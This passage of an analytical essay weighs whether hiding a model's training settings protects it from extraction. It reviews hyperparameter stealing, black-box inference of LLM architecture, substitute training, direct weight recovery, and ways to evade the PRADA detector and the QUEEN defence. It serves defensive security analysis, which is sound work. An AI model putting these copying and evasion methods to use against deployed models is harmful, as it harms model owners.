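Wang and Gong suggest that the service defend itself by rounding the weights before releasing them. They prove that moving the weights slightly away from the minimum, as rounding does, causes a proportional error in the estimate of λ. In the ridge example, the estimate is 10/w − 5, so changing the weight from 1 to 1.01 lowers the estimate from 5 to 4.90.

Rounding to one decimal changed the models' performance on test data by less than 2%. How much it protected λ depended on the penalty. On a diabetes dataset, it raised the error in estimating λ for ridge regression by a factor of about 10¹¹, but the estimate had been almost exact before rounding. For LASSO, which penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, the error rose by a factor of about 100, which still left the estimates within roughly 0.1% of the true values.

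Suppose a model trained on the same two points has a weight of 0.14, which the service rounds to 0.1. Under ridge regression, the estimate of λ rises from 66.4 to 95, an error of 43%. Under LASSO, λ = 2(Σxy − wΣx²) for a positive weight, so the estimate rises only from 18.6 to 19, an error of 2%. The ridge formula divides by the weight, which magnifies the effect of rounding when the weight is small.

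Rounding also failed to stop the customer from saving money. In a simulation using a support vector machine with rounded weights, the customer estimated λ from 10% of the data, came within about 0.1% of the full procedure's accuracy and finished six times faster. Rounding makes the estimate of λ less precise, but the customer needs only an approximate value.

### Why the equation does not give the learning rate

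Wang and Gong list the learning rate and the batch size among the settings their attack does not cover. The equation can reveal λ because λ is part of the objective, whereas the learning rate η and the number of epochs appear only in the procedure that minimises it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the update w ← w − η∇J(w) leaves the weights unchanged whatever η is. Weights that have reached the minimum are therefore consistent with every learning rate that could have brought them there.

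If training stops before the minimum, the result does depend on η. In the ridge example with λ = 5, the derivative of the objective is 20w − 20, so each update multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 20η. The table below shows the value the formula for λ gives at the final weight when training starts from w = 0.

| Learning rate | Updates | Final weight | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
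| 0.02 | 100 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.672 | 9.87 |
| 0.00528 | 10 | 0.672 | 9.87 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.922 | 5.84 |

After 100 updates, both learning rates give the same weight and the correct λ. After five updates they give different weights, but an attacker who sees a weight of 0.672 can't tell five updates at a learning rate of 0.01 from ten at 0.00528. The estimate of λ is also nearly twice the true value, because stopping early keeps the weight small, as a stronger penalty would.

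More weights could help separate the possibilities. Suppose the model has another weight whose distance to its minimum shrinks by a factor of 1 − 40η per update. Five updates with η = 0.01 leave 7.8% of that distance, while ten with η = 0.00528 leave 9.3%. An attacker who knew the starting weights, the data and λ could use this difference to work out both η and the number of updates.

For a neural network, that attacker would also need the random starting weights, the order of the batches and the optimiser's other settings. The trained weights may still carry a statistical trace of the learning rate. A metamodel might learn to detect it, but setting the gradient to zero doesn't reveal it.

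### Recovering the architecture of language models

More recently, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that a restricted interface can still reveal a model's architecture. Their attack, NightVision, uses response times and the log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model outputs. It mainly targets the hidden dimension d, the number of values that the model passes from layer to layer.

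The attack works because the last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from only d numbers. If an attacker puts the scores from many prompts into a table, with one row per prompt, at most d rows can be linearly independent. Counting the independent rows gives an estimate of d. Response times help estimate the number of layers and weights, since deeper models take longer to process a prompt.

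Across 32 open models, the estimates of d were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total number of weights were off by about 53%. The attack needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, which would cost more than $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

NightVision does not estimate training settings, and its method gives no obvious way to do so. The hidden dimension limits how many of a trained model's output vectors can be linearly independent, and depth affects its speed. Two models with the same architecture have the same limit and run at the same speed, even if their owners trained them with different learning rates.

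Owners may reveal training settings in other ways. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) notes that attackers can infer an architecture, and even training hyperparameters, from side information such as published plots of the training loss. These plots often show the number of epochs on an axis. Hardware can also leak parts of a network's design through its timing, power use or memory access, as Duddu and Rao (2019) describe in *AIRAVATA*. Compromised training software can leak an entire training recipe, as Rahaman and colleagues demonstrate.

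### How closely the same recipe reproduces a model

Even an attacker who knows every setting may not be able to reproduce the target. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, and GPUs can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measured how much these sources of randomness matter. They trained copies of a clothing classifier on Fashion-MNIST, using labels from the target and its exact training setup. Some copies also had the target's random seed for the starting weights, the batch order, or both. They repeated each run ten times.

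| Inputs | Both seeds the same | Same batch order only | Same starting weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Models trained on the same images with the same settings but different seeds agreed on 93.4% of test images, so an attacker with those images and settings would get a different answer from the target's on about one image in 15. Knowing both seeds as well raised agreement by only 0.3 points, which is about the sampling error for a test set of 10,000 images.

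The classifiers were about 90% accurate, so 93.4% agreement means they shared many of their mistakes. If one of the two was right whenever they disagreed, they made the same mistake on 6.7% of images, out of the 10% that each got wrong. The shared recipe would then account for at most two-thirds of the target's mistakes, and some of those would be on images that most classifiers get wrong.

Seeds mattered more on the adversarial examples, which were test images whose pixels the team had shifted by up to a tenth of the brightness range to mislead the target. Sharing both seeds raised agreement on these images by 6.5 points, while sharing only one didn't help. An attacker has almost no chance of learning both seeds, and even a copy that shared both disagreed with the target on about a quarter of the altered images.

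Jagielski and colleagues describe measuring agreement among the ten copies, but their table's caption compares the copies with the target, so it isn't entirely clear which comparison the 93.7% figure refers to. If the caption is right, GPU rounding may not be the only cause of the remaining disagreement. The copies learned from the target's labels, whereas the target presumably learned from the true ones, so the training data differed slightly even when the seeds matched.

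The experiment also doesn't measure how much the settings contribute, because every copy used the same ones. A comparison with copies trained at other learning rates would show whether matching the target's rate raises agreement. Agreement also depends on the task, so 93.4% isn't a general ceiling. On digits, Juuti and colleagues reached 97.9% with searched settings. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a maximum of 93.4% for an attacker with all the training data and hyperparameters, but this is apparently the same result, so it isn't independent confirmation.

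### Copying better without the owner's recipe

Another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues suggests that using a better training method can matter more than knowing which one the owner used. They gave the attacker all the target's training images without the labels, and let the attacker have the target label only a limited number of them. They trained some substitutes on only those labelled images, and others with MixMatch, a method that also guesses labels for the remaining images and trains on them. The table shows the substitutes' agreement with the target on test images.

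| Dataset | Method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Labelled images only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| House numbers | MixMatch | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labelled images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

The owner had labels for every training image, so it didn't need MixMatch, which guesses missing labels. For an attacker with few labels, MixMatch raised agreement with the target on CIFAR-10 by 35 points at 250 queries and by almost seven at 4,000. MixMatch with 250 queries did better than ordinary training with 4,000. The attacker also needs a large supply of suitable unlabelled images. Here they were the target's own training images, which is the most favourable case for the attacker.

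An attacker may be able to make an exact copy without any training. Jagielski and colleagues also recovered the weights of networks with a single hidden layer directly from their outputs. Each unit in that layer outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line, so the network's output bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker finds these bends by varying the input and uses the change in slope at each one to calculate the weights going into that unit. The attacker then solves a set of linear equations to get the weights of the output layer.

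This attack needs the target's raw outputs at high numerical precision, and the version described works only on networks with one hidden layer. The recovered weights may also differ from the originals, since doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the copy can match the target on inputs where trained substitutes disagree with it, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a learning rate or an epoch count.

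## Whether secrecy of training details protects a model

An owner who keeps a model's learning rate and epoch count secret may hope to make the model harder to copy. That hope rests on three premises:

- A copier needs the target's own training settings.
- A copier can't find out what those settings are.
- A copier can't replace them cheaply.

The argument for secrecy is that a copier needs hyperparameters that work, can't learn the owner's, and lacks the resources to search for others. Even a well-kept secret therefore protects the model only if that search is impractical. Claiming that copying requires the target's own values would be too strong, because it would mean that no others could work.

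### Testing the premises

When Juuti and colleagues tested extraction on digit recognition, copies trained with hyperparameters found by search ended up agreeing with the target as often as copies trained with the target's own hyperparameters, so the attacker did not need to know them. This might not hold for a target trained with very unusual settings.

Owners have better reason to assume that outsiders can't work out the hyperparameter values. None of the attacks on prediction interfaces described above recovers a learning rate or an epoch count. The values can still leak in other ways, but even complete secrecy doesn't stop an attacker who can copy the model without them.

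On digits, a hyperparameter search added eight minutes to the attack, compared with using copied settings, and required no additional queries. In their 2019 slides, Juuti and colleagues accordingly list "Hyperparameter protection unhelpful" among their conclusions.

### When hiding the settings raises the attacker's costs

A defender of secrecy can reply that digits are an easy case. In a data-free attack, each new candidate can require thousands or millions of queries, and a search on a large language model takes days of GPU time. If secrecy forces the attacker to run such a search, it offers some protection, even though it doesn't make copying impossible.

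However, publishing the target's training settings would remove little of the search in a data-free attack, so secrecy is not the main reason the attacker has to do it. The attacker has to choose a learning rate for the generator, which the settings wouldn't include because the owner never trained one. The attacker also has to decide how to divide queries between the generator and the substitute. Knowing the target's learning rate might suggest a starting point for the substitute, but the rest of the search would remain.

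An attacker who fine-tunes an open language model to copy a target trained from scratch would also have to search for a suitable learning rate, even if they knew the one the owner used.

Keeping training details secret hinders an attacker most when the owner and the attacker do nearly the same job. If both fine-tune the same open model, with 7 billion weights, on similar text, the owner's recipe might spare the attacker most of the hyperparameter search. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that a staged search for such a model takes about 80 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, hiding the recipe would cost the attacker about $160. That might deter a hobbyist, but it is unlikely to deter a company that wants to avoid paying for its own model.

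Tight limits on queries could make secrecy somewhat more useful. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which most deployed models accept no outside queries, and some of the others accept fewer than 100. Cross-validation scores are noisier with fewer labelled samples. At a true agreement of 83%, the standard error is 3.8 points with 100 samples and 5.3 points with 50, so an attacker with 50 is more likely to choose poor settings. Still, most of the protection comes from the query limit, which also leaves the attacker with very little training data.

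### Architecture

The slides treat architecture differently from the learning rate and epoch count. According to them, any mismatch between the target and substitute models makes altered images transfer less well, and "model confidentiality can help".

Juuti and colleagues trained digit classifiers with one to five layers and attacked each with substitute models of all five depths. They ran each of the 25 pairings ten times, with seven rounds of synthetic samples. The table below shows non-targeted transferability, the share of altered images that the target assigns to any wrong class. The paper gives the rates for pairs of equal depth and the relative change for every other pair, and the remaining rates are calculated from these.

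| Target | 1-layer substitute | 2-layer substitute | 3-layer substitute | 4-layer substitute | 5-layer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99.4% | 98.7% | 64.8% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| 2 layers | 19.4% | 64.6% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 25.2% |
| 3 layers | 11.6% | 11.8% | 78.4% | 39.7% | 36.9% |
| 4 layers | 10.1% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| 5 layers | 5.0% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

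Nineteen of the 20 mismatches lowered transferability. Two of the drops were smaller than one point, but many were large. For example, a one-layer substitute fooled a three-layer target 11.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a matching substitute.

By a rough calculation, hiding the architecture might prevent about a third of the alterations that would otherwise succeed, far more than hiding the learning rate does. If the attacker knows that the target has one of these five architectures and thinks each equally likely, the best single choice is a three-layer substitute, whose alterations transfer 39.7% of the time on average. An attacker who knew the architecture would average 58.8%.

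The attacker can partly make up for not knowing the training details by training several substitutes and keeping the best, as Papernot and colleagues suggested. Each test of an altered image uses one query, so comparing five substitutes on 100 images each takes 500 queries, plus any queries needed for the extra substitutes' synthetic samples. The attacker can also try to infer the architecture, which is easier to detect from a model's answers than most training settings are.

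The architecture matters less to an attacker who wants a working copy. A substitute with at least as many layers as the target usually agreed with it about as well as one with the same architecture, or better. Substitutes with fewer layers did worse, and some agreed with the target less after the synthetic queries than before. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore choose a deep network. Depth may matter more than the number of weights, since the three-layer network had about 1.09 million weights and the five-layer one only 0.49 million.

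All the substitutes in this experiment used copied settings. An attacker who searched for settings separately for each architecture might have lost less from a mismatch.

### Architecture when the attacker has no suitable images

Zhang and colleagues tested mismatches under harder conditions, training substitutes from scratch on the target's outputs for white noise. The targets classified clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The three architectures were a small fully connected network (MLP) with about 100,000 weights, LeNet with 400,000 and a resized AlexNet with 4 million. The table shows the substitutes' accuracy on real clothing images.

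| Target | Target's accuracy | MLP substitute | LeNet substitute | AlexNet substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 88.0% | 40.9% | 28.1% | 24.1% |
| LeNet | 90.7% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 25.1% |
| AlexNet | 91.1% | 11.5% | 15.8% | 23.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best substitute is neither the most complex one nor the one that matches the target's architecture. Their results support the point about complexity, but the matching architecture is the best substitute for every target. The claim about matching seems to compare the same substitute across different targets. Even then, it holds only for the AlexNet substitute, which scores 23.7% against an AlexNet target and 25.1% against LeNet. An attacker can choose only the substitute's architecture, so the relevant comparison is between substitutes for the same target.

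Read that way, the table supports hiding the architecture more strongly than the text does. An attacker who knew the target was LeNet would get 62.6%, compared with 25.1% for the better of the two wrong guesses. Unlike on digits, a larger substitute didn't make up for the mismatch.

White noise may explain much of this. It contains no clothes, so the attacker learns how the target behaves on noise and relies on the substitute to behave like the target on real images. Networks of the same design may generalise from noise in similar ways. The architecture seems to matter less with real images. When the same team trained substitutes from scratch on a target's outputs for 10,000 photographs, the ResNet-34, which matched the target's architecture, reached 20.1%, slightly below ResNet-18 at 21.8% and ResNet-50 at 21.1%.

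### Starting weights

Those three results are all poor compared with the target's accuracy of 78.4%. The target classified photographs from Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects in 256 categories. When Zhang and colleagues started the ResNet-34 substitute from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it reached 78.1% with the same 10,000 queries, 58 points higher than when it started from random weights.

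More queries can partly replace pre-training. The team also attacked a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy. A ResNet-50 substitute trained from scratch reached 18.1% with 100,000 queries and 77.8% with a million.

These results show that an attacker needs good starting weights or a large query budget, but not that the owner should hide which weights the target started from. Anyone can download ImageNet weights, and an attacker would probably try them without knowing anything about the target. If several public models are plausible, the attacker can fine-tune each on the same stored answers and compare them by cross-validation, without making more queries.

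Knowing the target's exact starting weights may still help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues argue that when target and substitute start from weights trained on the same dataset, those weights contain much information about the target. They also cite earlier work in which copies were worse when the target and the copy started from different weights. An owner who starts from private weights should therefore be better protected than one who fine-tunes a public model and keeps its name secret, since an attacker could guess which public model was used and download it.

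The language-model benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* may favour the attacker because the copy starts from a model in the same family as the target. Its attacks copy a Llama model with 70 billion weights into a smaller Llama model, and its tests of defences copy a large Qwen model into a small one. A model with no open relative may be harder to copy than these tests suggest.

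Readers of older research often can't tell how much starting weights helped. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, only seven state whether the target was pre-trained, and 18 state whether the substitute was.

### Protecting the recipe instead of the model

Secrecy can protect a training recipe even when it doesn't protect the model. Someone who copies a model successfully has a network that answers much like the target, but still doesn't know how the owner trained the target. A rival with the recipe could train a new model from scratch, without depending on the target's answers or inheriting its mistakes, and could reuse the recipe for the next version.

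The premises are more plausible for a rival who wants the recipe itself, because other settings that suit a substitute model don't replace it and querying the target doesn't reveal most of it. The secret's value depends on what the recipe contains. Finding a learning rate and an epoch count for a small classifier takes little computation, but a full recipe for a large model may also record how the owner selected and ordered the data and which expensive experiments failed. The rival would still need the data and the computing power to use it.

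Owners may also have a legal reason to keep training details secret. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law currently protects machine learning models as trade secrets, and that owners can't enforce their ownership once a model has leaked. If trade secret law also covers training recipes, an owner who published one would lose that protection, even if the recipe didn't help anyone copy the model.

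### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military codes, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. A design tends to leak because many people use it, and it is hard to change afterwards, whereas a key is short and easy to replace.

Training settings work poorly as a secret key because several employees usually know them and the owner can't change them without retraining the model. More fundamentally, an eavesdropper needs the key to read an encrypted message, but an attacker can copy a model without knowing its training settings.

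The principle fits the design of defences better. Juuti and colleagues applied it to their detector, which checks a client's queries for signs of extraction. For each query, the detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier query that the target put in the same class. They expected these distances to be roughly normally distributed for ordinary queries. An attacker who makes synthetic samples with a fixed step size produces many nearly equal distances. The detector raises an alarm when the distances fail a statistical test for normality.

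The team tested the detection method by assuming an attacker who knows all of it, including the alarm threshold. Such an attacker can send dummy queries chosen to make the distances look normal. An attack on the digit classifier with 1,600 real queries needed at least 14,274 dummies. Across all the attacks and both tasks, the attacker needed roughly three to ten times as many dummies as real queries. These figures are lower bounds, because the team calculated which distances would avoid an alarm without generating the queries.

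The attacker in this test knew everything about the detector, including the threshold, which is the closest thing the detector has to a key. The test is therefore stricter than Kerckhoffs's principle requires, yet the detector still multiplied the number of queries the attacker needed. In contrast, hiding the training settings delayed an attacker on the same digit task by eight minutes.

Under the principle, owners should judge a model's protection as if the attacker already knew its training details, and should not count secrecy as a defence. They don't have to publish those details.

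### The attacker's settings in tests of defences

If attackers can find good training settings, a test of a defence should assume the attacker has them. For example, with a threshold that produced no false alarms on digits, the detector caught two of the attacks after 120 to 140 queries, soon after they moved from the 100 seed samples to synthetic ones. If the owner then blocks the client, the attacker still has the labelled seeds and can train on them for as long as they like.

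On those seeds, searched settings give 82.9% agreement and hand-set settings give 40.0%, with the same detector and stolen labels. Someone who tested only hand-set settings would conclude that the owner had lost almost nothing, even though an attacker using searched settings would have a fairly good copy.

Other defences change the target's answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, describe one that returns false probabilities intended to make the substitute learn in the wrong direction. With the usual loss, the gradient for each of the substitute's raw outputs is

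s − t,

where s is the substitute's probability for the class and t is the probability in the target's answer. The defender can't see the attacker's substitute, so it estimates s with models of its own. For queries that it judges risky, it replaces t with 2s − t. The gradient becomes s − (2s − t) = −(s − t), which has the same size but the opposite sign.

Suppose the target gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a cat and 0.1 of being a dog, while the substitute gives 0.8 and 0.2. Training the substitute on the target's true probabilities would raise its probability for "cat" towards 0.9. QUEEN would instead return 0.7 and 0.3, and training on those would lower it. "Cat" is still the most likely label, so the change doesn't affect an attacker who keeps only the most likely label for this image.

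The table shows how accurate the substitutes were after 50,000 queries, depending on how the attacker used the answers.

| Task | QUEEN, all probabilities | QUEEN, top label only | QUEEN, best attack | No defence, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 81.17% | 84.24% | 87.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 53.47% | 58.37% | 66.74% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 0.5% | 69.88% | 70.19% | 80.79% |
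| Caltech256 | 0.39% | 69.41% | 72.44% | 83.57% |

An attacker who trains directly on the false probabilities that QUEEN returns gets a copy that does no better than random guessing. Training only on the labels brings the copy's accuracy to within five points of the best attack on every task. This change is simple and doesn't require knowing the target's settings or how the defence works internally. Against the best attack, QUEEN lowers the copy's accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 11 points on the other tasks. It also lowers the target's own accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

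Chen and colleagues deserve credit for including the stronger attacks, which undercut their most striking result. They also gave the attacker the target's architecture to make the substitutes as accurate as possible, which is a sensible way to test a worst case, even though their description of the attacker rules out that knowledge. But they don't appear to state the substitutes' learning rate or epoch count, or whether they adjusted these for each defence. Readers therefore can't tell how close the "best attack" figures are to what a determined attacker could achieve.

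Searching for settings is harder when a defence falsifies the target's answers, because the attacker also uses those answers to compare candidates. A search that scored candidates by how well they matched QUEEN's probabilities would favour candidates that had learned the false values. PRADA's search would probably have worked against QUEEN unchanged, because it scores only the predicted labels, and the defended target's labels were still 90.01% accurate on CIFAR-10.

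The 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* keeps the attacker's settings the same with and without the defence. To test a defence that alters the target's responses, it trains one substitute on the original responses and another on the altered ones, using the same queries and training configuration. Any difference between the substitutes therefore comes from the altered responses. This cleanly measures a defence's effect on a fixed attack, but it doesn't show how much protection remains if the attacker chooses new settings for the altered text.

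Some attackers in the benchmark adapt by paraphrasing the responses, or by translating them into French and back, to weaken hidden markers that would identify a copy. But they also keep the same training configuration. A further run could let them search briefly over learning rates, which would take about five GPU-hours per defence by Rahaman and colleagues' estimates.

Research on model inversion suggests that this gap can distort results. This related attack tries to reconstruct a model's training data, such as photographs of faces. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers often test recent defences against attacks that keep their published loss, optimiser and hyperparameters, even when the defence changes the gradients the attack relies on. It argues that such tests have exaggerated how much privacy the leading defences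 provide. The size of the effect may not carry over to extraction, which optimises a substitute's weights rather than images, but the concern still applies because a defence can look strong simply by making the old settings unsuitable.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers with more knowledge, because this gives a better idea of the worst case. They point out that researchers who study adversarial examples already expect defences to face attacks adapted to them. For extraction, this could mean giving the attacker the target's architecture, running a new search for each defence, and reporting how many candidates the search tried. Any of the target's answers that the attacker holds back to compare candidates should count towards the query budget.

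### What secrecy costs outside scrutiny

Secrecy also affects researchers who do not intend to copy a model. They may need to know exactly how the owner trained it to reproduce a published result or find out why the model makes certain errors. Hiding the settings can hinder this work more than it hinders copying, because a copier can use other settings, but a researcher who does so is no longer repeating the same experiment.

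That harm depends on how much the owner hides. Outsiders can learn little about whether a model is safe or fair from a learning rate and an epoch count alone, and would usually learn more from the training data and the results of internal tests. An owner gives up little protection by publishing the two numbers, but outsiders gain much from them only if they also know the other training details.

Publishing the whole training recipe is a harder choice, since a rival could use it too. Research on attacks raises a similar problem. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their code and describe their experiments in detail, but acknowledge that released code can help malicious users.

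A model's owner can disclose different details to different groups, as the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires for general-purpose AI models. Providers must document their training methods and main design choices, and give the documents to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build such a model into their own products receive separate documentation, which covers its architecture and number of weights, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The Act exempts some open-source models from both documentation requirements. Regulators can therefore examine a training method without the owner disclosing it to rivals. More people receive details of the architecture than of the training method, although the experiments on transferability suggest that the architecture is more useful to an attacker.
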